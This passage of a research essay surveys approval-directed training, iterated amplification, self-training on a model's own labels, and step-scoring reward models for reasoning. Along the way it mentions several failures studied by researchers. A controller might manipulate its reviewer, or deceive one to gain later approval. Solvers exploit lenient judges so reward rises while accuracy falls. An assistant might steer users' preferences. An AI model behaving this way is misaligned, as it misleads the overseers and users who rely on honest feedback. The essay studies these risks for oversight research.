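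A reviewer can also approve a step that only looks good. Christiano requires the evaluation to be sound, meaning that the controller can't learn to propose useless actions that withstand criticism. He once suggested filtering proposals through a slightly less intelligent system, but withdrew the idea because the stronger systems might implicitly communicate with the filter, so its lower intelligence would guarantee little. The second network and the other assistants may catch some misleading proposals, but they can't help if a proposal manipulates the reviewer into approving it before they can object.

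### Questions that may not decompose

MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a longer criticism by Yudkowsky in 2018, with Christiano's replies. It addresses a more ambitious version of the same idea, in which many copies of a system work for a short time and pass questions to one another. Yudkowsky objects that a collection of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy as a whole. He compares such a collection to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible answers in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The person can follow every rule correctly without knowing what the conversation is about.

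Annotated functional programming allows the same thing. Ought points out that a system with queries and pointers can simulate any Turing machine if each worker carries out one step. A reviewer could confirm that every step follows the machine's instructions without knowing whether the machine answers the original question. The locality argument still technically holds, because an earlier step chose this machine, and that step was a mistake if the machine is the wrong one. But the reviewer may be unable to judge that choice, and the thousands of correct steps that follow are no evidence that it was right.

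To test the limits of decomposition, Yudkowsky imagines copies that know arithmetic and stop working after a day, which is long enough for them to learn algebra. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. No everyday comparison would explain the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He expects such copies to succeed only by running a program they don't understand.

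Christiano agrees that trustworthy copies could together carry out a harmful search, and that his approach works only if it can increase ability without such a search. But he thinks even people who work for short periods will eventually reach good enough answers. He says he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether intellectual work can be decomposed, and he hopes to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. Yudkowsky accepts that exact copies of a trustworthy person would avoid many of the usual dangers, and that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. He doubts that we could make such exact copies, and Christiano doesn't rely on them.

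A skill can also be harder to learn in pieces than as a whole. A network can learn translation from pairs of sentences. To reach the same quality through explicit questions, it might have to use linguistics to work out why each phrase means what it does, which could be harder than translating. In that case the decomposition exists, but the trained controller can't carry it out.

### Can it compete with training on results?

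Christiano expects an approval-directed system to be only as good as the weaker of the system and its reviewer, because it acts only when an action looks good to both. In chess, for example, it would make moves the reviewer thinks are good, while a program trained on wins could discover moves no reviewer would have recommended. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he says the method would not match the best existing systems in most areas, and the need for human understanding may reduce performance considerably. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MONA* that their method may also perform worse, since it too optimizes one step at a time, using an overseer's foresight rather than observed outcomes.

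For the transit system, a competitor could train on something measurable, such as predicted passenger numbers, and would probably do better on that measure. It couldn't train on the true quality of a design either, since nobody can measure that. Christiano wants an approval-directed system to be able to do any task that we can automate, without using many more resources than the alternative. If it can't, organisations will be under pressure to use the alternative.

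In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017), Jessica Taylor thinks this goal cannot be achieved for some kinds of system. She criticizes ALBA, a later design by Christiano for training increasingly capable systems under the supervision of others. She argues that it can match only what systems achieve by learning from feedback, not what they achieve through search or logic. Such feedback is available for object recognition but largely unavailable for philosophy, because the person giving it also needs a way to reason about philosophy.

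Taylor also thinks that the central assumptions are hard to analyse. To prove that breaking questions into smaller ones works, we would need a mathematical model of people reasoning with limited time and computing power, and she knows of no model under which the scheme would work. Without one, the case rests on claims that each part is plausible, which are hard to build a proof on. The lack of a model also leaves two premises of the locality argument unproven, that the reviewer does not err and that the question can be decomposed. The induction for the list is exact because both premises are obviously true for the list.

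In his reply, Christiano says that learning is the most important part of today's powerful systems, so it makes sense to begin there. He doesn't expect a formal proof, but thinks that plausible assumptions backed by very good evidence could be enough. Taylor nevertheless agrees that attacking the whole problem directly is useful, and says that ALBA considerably improved her understanding of it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, returned to the idea in 2026. He doesn't think Christiano's proposed methods for building approval-directed systems would work very well. He also doubts that people could review plans at the necessary scale. A person considers several plans per second, so an AI doing enough work to make a difference would probably need billions or trillions of reviews. A model trained to replace the reviewer might fail where it differs from the reviewer, and even a perfect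 copy could not judge a technical idea the reviewer had never heard of.

But Byrnes still wants to judge a plan by the reviewer's present approval. A system that tries to earn approval later may find it worthwhile to deceive the reviewer. If it judges the plan by what the reviewer would think of it now, any deception counts against the plan. His example is people who take pride in their honesty because someone they admire values it. They may refuse to deceive that person even when they are sure they would succeed, because they imagine the person's disapproval while still considering the plan.

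Byrnes says he doesn't yet know how to turn this into a method for building safe AI. His example also concerns a person's motives, not their technical judgement. He notes that an imagined role model can influence how a physicist behaves even if the role model couldn't evaluate string theory. Similarly, a controller could sincerely want the reviewer's approval and still not know which step of an unfamiliar algorithm is correct.

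## Can a network help to produce its own training targets?

A controller trained on a reviewer's scores is limited by what the reviewer understands. In iterated amplification, a later proposal by Christiano, the network being trained helps the human overseer. The overseer divides a hard question into easier ones, the network answers those, and the overseer combines the answers. The network then learns to give the combined answer directly, so it can help with harder questions.

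*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tests this on five algorithmic tasks and describes it as learning algorithms without access to ground-truth labels.

### Overseer, predictor and learner

The system has three parts. The overseer, H, chooses the easier questions and combines the replies. The learner, X, is the network that should eventually answer hard questions by itself. The predictor, H′, is a second network that learns to imitate the overseer, whose time would be expensive if the overseer were a person. Four processes run at the same time:

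1. The overseer receives a question, asks the learner a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and gives an answer. The system saves the whole transcript.
2. The predictor trains on these transcripts to reproduce each of the overseer's decisions, meaning every subquestion and the final answer.
3. The predictor takes the overseer's place and answers many more questions with the learner's help. The system saves each question with its answer.
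4. The learner trains on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

Only the predictor receives labels for intermediate steps. The learner is trained on questions and final answers, as in end-to-end training. The predictor has to keep training because the replies it combines change as the learner improves.

At first the learner answers at random, so its replies are useless. But the overseer can answer some questions without help, and the learner learns from those answers. The learner's replies then help the overseer answer slightly harder questions, and these answers become the next targets.

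### The 13th power of a permutation

One of the tasks is to apply a permutation many times. A permutation σ sends each of the numbers from 1 to N to a different number in the same range, and σᵏ(x) is the number reached from x after k applications. The overseer uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Computing the 13th power of a permutation requires applying its 6th power twice and the permutation itself once. An example is the permutation 1 → 3 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 7 → 4 → 1.

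| Question | Subquestions and replies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| σ¹³(1) | σ⁶(1) = 7, σ⁶(7) = 8, σ(8) = 5 | 5 |
| σ⁶(1) | σ³(1) = 2, σ³(2) = 7 | 7 |
| σ⁶(7) | σ³(7) = 3, σ³(3) = 8 | 8 |
| σ³(1) | σ(1) = 3, σ(3) = 6, σ(6) = 2 | 2 |

Christiano and colleagues call a single application of σ, such as σ(8), a primitive question. The system always answers it correctly by looking it up in the input. Squares and cubes of σ need only such lookups, so their targets are right as soon as the predictor has learned the rules. Once the learner can compute squares and cubes, it can help produce targets for the 4th to 7th powers, then the 8th to 15th, and so on up to the 63rd.

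The system never works through the whole table for one question. When the 13th power comes up in training, the learner answers both questions about the 6th power without dividing them further.

### Five tasks and their results

The overseer in these experiments was a hand-written program. The last column shows how many times the system had to consult it.

| Task | Question | The overseer's method | Queries |
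|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σᵏ(x)? | Apply half the power twice, and σ once more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Ask for the two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
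| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for its distance to y and add one | 24,000 |

Finding the first vertex on the shortest path works differently from the other decompositions, because the overseer starts by giving the learner the same question. The learner answers directly instead of passing the question on, so the recursion ends. The overseer then compares this answer with an alternative, which may be a random neighbour of x. If only one of the two is next to x, the overseer returns that one. If both are, it uses the learner's distance estimates to return the one closer to the destination. The result only has to be slightly better than the learner's first answer to be a useful training target.

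Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever the learner matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The predictor and the learner produced those answers, so the threshold measured agreement with the system's own targets rather than accuracy.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with training the same kind of network on correct answers, and report that amplification solved the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the overseer. Amplification reduced only the overseer's work, since the learner still trained on a huge number of pairs, which the predictor produced. Producing a pair took between three and ten calls to both networks, and training used each pair about ten times. Producing the pairs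 therefore took about as much computation as learning from them, which roughly doubled the total.

### How errors compound across levels

Errors can accumulate along a run of steps, and in amplification they can also pass from one level of questions to the next. Suppose the learner gets squares right 99% of the time and makes no new mistakes at higher levels. Computing the 32nd power means applying the square 16 times, so if the errors are independent, the answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%. Because a permutation never sends two different numbers to the same place, a wrong intermediate value gives a wrong answer unless a second error cancels the first.

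The learner may also imitate its targets imperfectly. The last column of the table shows the results if this adds a 1% chance of error at every level above squaring.

| Power | Errors in squaring only | Further errors at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 4th | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 8th | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 16th | 92.3% | 86.0% |
| 32nd | 85.1% | 73.2% |

The accuracy curves that Christiano and colleagues published for this task are ordered as we would expect if errors compound. The learner is always less accurate than the amplified system it imitates, and the amplified system at one level is slightly less accurate than the learner at the level below. Accuracy isn't capped at 99%, though, because the amplified system's accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approaches 100%, which gives the learner nearly perfect targets for them and lets it keep improving.

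The network has to become very accurate. To get the 32nd power right 99% of the time, it must get squares right about 99.94% of the time, even if no level adds mistakes of its own. The overseer's lookups make this accuracy possible for permutations. If the answers to the lowest-level questions were unreliable, longer training wouldn't remove those errors from the targets.

### Right answers by another route

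The learner does not have to follow the overseer's decomposition. In the example, it could use the fact that the permutation returns to 1 after eight applications. Since 13 = 8 + 5, it could then count five places along the cycle and get 5, the same answer as the overseer's method. Like the sorting networks that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined, a learner with perfect answers may be running a different algorithm from the one that produced its labels.

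Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But the same flexibility allows amplification to provide substitutes for missing answers without ensuring that the network follows the intended steps.

The tasks also had known answers, so the researchers could measure success. In permutation powering, the overseer's program could have solved every problem without the network if someone had run it down to single applications of the permutation. The experiment therefore shows that the training process can work when good decompositions are available. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn to imitate them. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which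 announced this work, describes the idea as in its very early stages.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how to break down a comparison of two transit systems. The overseer would ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness would lead to questions about likely passenger numbers, delays and waiting times. They argue that this breakdown can be inefficient as long as it leads to a better judgement than the learner would reach alone.

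The difficulty is in answering the questions at the bottom of the tree. A planner can look up the length of a line, but nobody can look up how many people will use it in thirty years. Combining the replies also requires value judgements, such as how to weigh cost against convenience, which the learner would have to learn from the overseer's answers.

Even perfect decompositions may produce targets that a network can't learn. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use multiplication as an example. An overseer could divide 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and continue until only simple products remained. But a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single call, even from correct answers. The full tree of subquestions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and one call can't always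 do the same computation. A system could answer easy questions in one call and decompose hard ones, though it would need a way to identify the hard ones.

### Training on answers to slightly longer problems

A network that works slightly beyond its training range can produce new targets without any decomposition. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) first trained a small transformer on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The network then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and the researchers added its answers to the training data as if they were correct. After more training, it answered sums with 18 digits, and so on. It eventually added numbers of 100 digits almost perfectly, although the researchers gave it no correct answers beyond the original two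 million.

This worked less well on harder tasks. When the numbers were written in the usual order, with the most significant digit first, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The wrong answers were often too short because the network had dropped digits. Lee and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

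For multiplication, they also trained five networks from different starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the networks were right 31% of the time on average, while the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Without filtering, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both filters, it was nearly perfect, and by round 31 the networks could multiply two nine-digit numbers.

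The filters use knowledge about the task, though not correct answers. The length filter relies on longer problems having longer answers. Voting can't remove shared mistakes, as in Checkers Jumping, but for finding paths through mazes it worked about as well as a program that checked every move.

Lee and colleagues call the collapse an "error avalanche", in which wrong targets make the network worse on the next length and it then produces even more wrong targets. To find out how many errors the process could tolerate, they corrupted some of the targets. Dropping digits or changing them by one, the kinds of mistakes the networks made, did more harm than replacing answers with random numbers. This fits the earlier finding that systematic errors in labels are worse than random ones.

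The networks tolerated more corruption in round 20 than in round 5. They kept repeating their old mistakes, and their accuracy on wrongly labelled examples fell over time, but they could still generalise correctly to longer sums. One reason errors needn't compound as they do in the permutation table is that a network can learn the rule most targets follow and treat the mistakes as exceptions, as long as the mistakes don't follow a rule of their own.

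However, if the network has learned a shortcut that works for up to 16 digits, training it on its own answers will reinforce the same shortcut on longer sums. The sums were also random, so they would seldom have contained the long carries that exposed faults in the Neural GPU's addition.

Some conditions are harder to meet outside arithmetic. The trainer must be able to generate problems and increase their difficulty gradually. When the training data contained only products, without intermediate steps, the networks couldn't get far enough beyond their training range to start the process. Lee and colleagues also found a schedule that reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but it chose which lengths to add next by test accuracy, which requires correct answers.

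### Building labels from parts

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, combine self-training with decomposition. A network answers the parts of a larger problem, a rule combines the answers into a label, and the network trains to give that label directly. They also analyse when the label will be right. Let ε be the probability that at least one part has a wrong answer, and ξ the probability that the rule would give a wrong result even if every part were right. The probability ρ of a wrong label then satisfies

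ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

If a problem has eight parts and the network gets each wrong 1% of the time, ε is at most 8%, even if the errors aren't independent. With a rule that always works, like the one for permutations, the combined labels are wrong at most 8% of the time, so they are more accurate than the network's direct answers whenever it gets more than 8% of whole problems wrong.

First, this can fail if the network's solutions to the parts are too unreliable. In one experiment, a transformer had to find a route through a row of connected rooms, and the rule joined its routes through single rooms. A network that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average accuracy of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms after 12 rounds, while one that initially solved 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

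The second is a faulty rule. For addition, Shin and colleagues split long numbers into blocks, added the blocks separately and wrote the sums side by side. This correctly gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377, but for 1160 + 2245 the blocks give 33 and 105, so the label is 33105 instead of 3405. Both block sums are already correct, so a more accurate network would produce the same wrong label. Without a filter, the network improved at first and then got worse. When the researchers removed every sum with a carry between blocks, the network kept improving and also solved test sums with such carries, perhaps because it had seen carries inside the blocks.

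The third failure is harder to notice because every label can be correct. In another task, the network had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The labelling rule found the longest run in each half of the string and took the longer of the two. For 01111 and 11200 it gives four ones, but the whole string contains six in a row. Removing such cases leaves only correct labels, but then no label is longer than the longest run in either half. The network's overall accuracy was high, but with or without this filtering, it was almost always wrong when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half.

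A trainer who looked only at average accuracy would miss the problem. The two filters in these experiments came from people who understood exactly when the rules fail. In a task like transit design, two separately planned lines could affect each other, like a carry between blocks, and the trainer might not know which combinations to exclude.

### Language models as their own teachers

Shin and colleagues also tested language models, starting with short programs made of text-processing commands. The model first learned 119 commands one by one. It then wrote the command for each step of a longer task, and the system joined the commands into a label. Training on these labels worked far better than training on the model's direct attempts. The benefit also held for programs of five and six commands, although the training programs had at most four.

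Accuracy again depended on training coverage. It averaged 88% on programs whose commands had all appeared in combinations during training, 73% when one command had appeared only by itself, and 46% when every command had.

For questions that require several facts, each answer became part of the next question. To find when the issuer of the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, for example, the model first had to name King George III and then find when he died. In the first round, the combined labels were right 45% of the time for a two-billion-parameter model and 65% for a nine-billion-parameter one. All the models improved, but the smallest gained least.

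In all of these experiments, people or existing datasets supplied the decompositions, though Christiano and colleagues also trained a predictor to imitate the overseer's. *D-CORE* (2026) goes further by having a language model divide requests that involve software tools into subtasks, work through them and train on the combined solution. This method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, but the model may still divide a request badly.

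Imperfect labels can be enough to start training a network if a checker is available to score its answers later. Shin and colleagues had a network apply five operations to a string and rewarded it only for a right answer. When trained on rewards alone, it never produced a right answer. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of which were right, it improved steadily. This approach could help with problems whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find by chance.

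Without a decomposition or a checker, the usual method is to use the model's most common answer as the training target. *Phantom Gains* (2026) followed a model trained this way on mathematics problems from one difficulty range.

| Training round | Average accuracy | Problems gained since the start | Problems lost since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58.6% | 57 | 33 |
| 2 | 60.5% | 119 | 59 |
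| 3 | 59.0% | 145 | 88 |

The model kept learning to solve additional problems but also kept losing the ability to solve others, and by the third round its average was falling. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems hardly changed.

A model may also need to be fairly good before its own feedback helps. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles about two or three people, then gave them puzzles with up to eight. The accuracy of a model with one billion parameters rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while that of a model with four billion improved by about a third. The paper suggests that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles, below which wrong feedback outweighs useful feedback.

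Another approach is to have a model judge answers instead of providing them. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers to a set of hard integrals. GPT-4o could solve 42% of the integrals and the other model 50%, but training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the other model's score to 67%. So a model can sometimes learn from a judge to solve problems the judge can't, at least when a solution is easier to check than to find.

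The same method sometimes failed on a number puzzle in which a small model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and a fixed copy of that model judged the results. Simonds and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the model found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true performance fell while its reward stayed high. With the fourth and most explicit set, the model improved as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic. Simonds and colleagues had used that program to identify false approvals while refining the instructions to reduce them.

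## Does it help if the steps are written in words by a language model?

Christiano wanted the controller's memory to consist of phrases so that a reviewer could judge a step without knowing how later steps would use it. A language model that solves a problem in writing produces such phrases without any special format. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of written solutions to mathematics problems. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. To find the numerator, a model might write:

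1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

A reviewer can check step 5 by multiplying out the bracket in step 4. If the model had written 5x = 6x − 7, the reviewer could mark the mistake before seeing that it leads to x = 7. The equation also means the same thing whatever the model writes next, unlike an 8 in an unlabelled memory cell.

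Written solutions are looser than annotated functional programs, though. The reviewer may have to read everything since the question instead of a few phrases. The model can also write vague sentences, skip the hard part, or use a sentence to mean something other than what it ordinarily means.

### Training a step scorer

Process supervision scores each written step. Researchers in this field call the alternative, scoring only the final answer, outcome supervision.

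People can't read every solution a model writes during training, so they label a sample, and a second language model learns to predict their labels. Its usual name is a process reward model, or step scorer in plainer words. It reads the question and the steps so far, and gives the probability rₜ that step t is correct. If the human label yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the loss for a solution is

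L = −Σₜ [yₜ ln rₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − rₜ)].

A scorer that gives 0.9 to a correct step and 0.3 to a wrong one has a total loss of −ln 0.9 − ln 0.7 ≈ 0.46 on the two steps.

Lightman and colleagues compare whole solutions by multiplying their step scores, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025). Six steps scored 0.98 each give a product of 0.89, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces it to 0.09. The product also penalizes length, since 30 steps at 0.98 give only 0.55. Lightman and colleagues also tried the lowest step score, but the product worked best.

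### What human step labels achieved

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. One version learned from the final answers alone, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and a majority vote or a scorer selected one.

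Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people look through solutions with the right answer for mistakes that a result checker would miss.

| Solver's training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
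| Answers only | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps hardly changed the final answers but made the reasoning much more accurate. In one problem, a solver trained on answers had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get 12. Training on answers reinforces this false sentence because the final answer is right.

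The last column is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if either rater finding it was enough.

The scorer trained on final answers agreed surprisingly well with human judgements of individual steps. It was trained on solutions in which every step was labelled right or wrong according to the final answer, but its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is more likely to help produce a result that people rate highly.

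They also used the step scorer to train the solver further. The solver proposed 96 versions of the next step, the system kept the one with the highest score, and the solver continued from there. The solver then trained on the solutions built this way. Since each step counts as a separate episode, this is approval-directed training with a learned reviewer. Some process supervision also gives a step credit for what follows it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, the credit for each word is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones.

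Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4, and many more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. People marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers tested only how well a scorer could pick a correct solution out of a large set, and didn't train the solver on the scores. The solution that the step scorer ranked highest was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

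On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the step scorer picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The two scorers had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large step scorer to supply all the step labels. Training on step labels worked better than training on answers at every amount of data. They think Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage because that study had too few step labels.

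Annotators in both studies had help judging the steps. Uesato and colleagues showed theirs a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only the correct final answer, because a full solution might have biased them towards one method. Their labels therefore teach a model to write valid steps, not to follow a particular algorithm. Lightman and colleagues also used the correct answers to choose what to label. They looked for solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the scorer must have missed a mistake in each of those. They estimate that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Someone reviewing a transit plan would have no final answer to consult and no list of plans known to be wrong.

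### Step labels without people

A result checker can replace the human labellers. The trainer cuts a solution off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and uses the share of right answers as the label for that step. *MM-PRM* (2025) names Math-Shepherd as an example of this method. Suppose a model finishes the fraction problem eight times from each of three points:

| Last step written | Completions that end in 14 | Label |
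|---|---|---|
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 (a mistake) | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

In the last row, one completion corrected the mistake. This labeling requires no people, but it does require many completions. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions to each question and eight completions from each intermediate step. If every solution has five such steps, one question requires 600 completions.

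The share of right answers estimates the chance of success if this model writes the remaining steps. This chance is Q^π from Q-learning, so the label depends on both the step and the model. If the model succeeds only 2% of the time from a good first step on a hard problem, there is a 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% chance that all eight completions will fail and the step will get a label of 0. A false step can get a high label if the model usually reaches the right answer anyway. For example, the claim that there are two days in a day would probably score well, because most completions after it would still end in 12.

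The method also needs a known answer. If nobody knew that the numerator was 14, the trainer could instead count the completions that agree with the model's most common answer. But the label would then measure how reliably a step leads to that answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### How well do step scorers find mistakes?

More recent tests are less encouraging than those of Lightman and colleagues. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step scorers typically fail on problems harder than the two standard sets most were built for, and that they did worse than ordinary language models told to criticize a solution step by step. *BioPRM* (2026) likewise says that two benchmarks for finding mistakes, ProcessBench and PRMBench, expose the limitations of learned step scorers.

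A scorer must be more reliable when a solver is trained on its scores than when it only ranks finished solutions, because the solver can learn to write whatever the scorer overrates. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) considers step scorers problematic as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls them gameable and opaque, and replaces them with programmed checks that each operation receives and returns the right type of data. Persuasive wording doesn't affect these checks, but a program can still pass them with data that has the right type and the wrong content.

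Researchers are still working on step scorers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains one on some of Lightman and colleagues' labels, along with solutions where only the answer is labeled right or wrong, and uses it in reinforcement learning. Research projects like this are weak evidence of how companies train their largest models.

*PRO-Step* (2026) points out that most work on step scorers still concerns formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. Its own scorer is for models that look up documents as they reason, and it has to judge both whether a step is logical and whether the documents support it. *BioPRM* scores the steps of laboratory protocols. In fields like these, the people or models that label the steps need to know the subject, because calculation can't settle every disagreement.

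### Foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, is for cases where an overseer may not recognise a harmful plan even after seeing its results. The overseer scores each step by how useful it is likely to be, and training ignores what the step later leads to.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If training rewards the users' total satisfaction, the assistant may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If training rewards each reply only for its own rating, a reply earns no extra reward for changing what users want later. The assistant could still change users' preferences by accident, but training wouldn't favour it.

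Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in experiments that included two-step tasks for language models. MONA prevented tricks spread over several steps that ordinary reinforcement learning taught. The researchers could count these tricks because they had designed the tasks. MONA does not ensure that the overseer's forecasts are right. If a planner wrongly believes that a new tram line will relieve the city centre, the model will learn to propose similar lines. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about computer chips. An engineer can improve a layout by measuring its power use and area, but judging each design step takes detailed knowledge of how to design layouts.

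### Written criteria

*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, gives reviewers a rubric for judging steps. A good step is correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and a reasonable way to approach the problem. An "OK" step is correct but adds little. Reviewers must mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort.

The last rule keeps guesses out of the labels. Lightman and colleagues used a similar rule that allowed only computations people could easily verify. But a rule like this also trains a model to avoid correct steps that the reviewer can't check quickly, and an unfamiliar algorithm may need those steps.

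A rubric can make reviewers apply the same standards, but they still have to judge whether a statement is accurate. They often get this wrong, even in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers 30 test questions and accepted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step labels because the annotator often disagreed with others or the problem was ambiguous. To judge a statement such as "this junction causes most of the delays", reviewers would first need an expert's judgement to compare with their own.

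### Models that grade themselves

Simonds and colleagues, who had one model judge another's integrals, also ran simpler experiments in which a small model judged its own answers. According to a program that also checked the integrals, the model approved about 10% of the wrong answers and rejected about 10% of the right ones. The model's accuracy still improved, but its rate of false approvals gradually rose. The judge was a fixed copy of the original model, and Simonds and colleagues think that using a fixed judge may be why progress stopped in a related experiment.

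Whether such a judge is good enough depends on how often the solver is right. If a share p of its answers are correct, and the judge makes 10% errors in both directions, the share of approved answers that are correct is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

| Correct answers before judging | Correct among approved answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

Most of the approved answers would be wrong on problems that the solver rarely gets right. A trainer most needs help with these problems, and the judge may make even more errors on them.

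Proofs are harder to grade than integrals because the whole argument has to be right. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a model had solved five of six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* says that three former winners graded the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao had said shortly before that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", meaning the many long proofs that training would require.

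Even fewer people can grade answers to research problems. First Proof is a set of ten such problems chosen by specialists in each field. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that attempts are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, OpenAI considered at least five of its attempts likely to be right, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one submission OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

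### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a way out, which is to write the proof so formally that a program can check every line. *Step-Wise Formal Verification* gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B.
3. A, from line 1.
4. B implies A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. A implies that B implies A, from lines 1 and 4.

Each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the program can check the proof without using the meanings of A and B. Christiano's argument that correct steps guarantee a correct result holds exactly here, because the reviewer is a program that applies the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs.

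In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that show why this kind of check matters. An unreleased model wrote them, and they form 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and that most took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers have only the text for the others, and OpenAI warned that some of those might contain errors.

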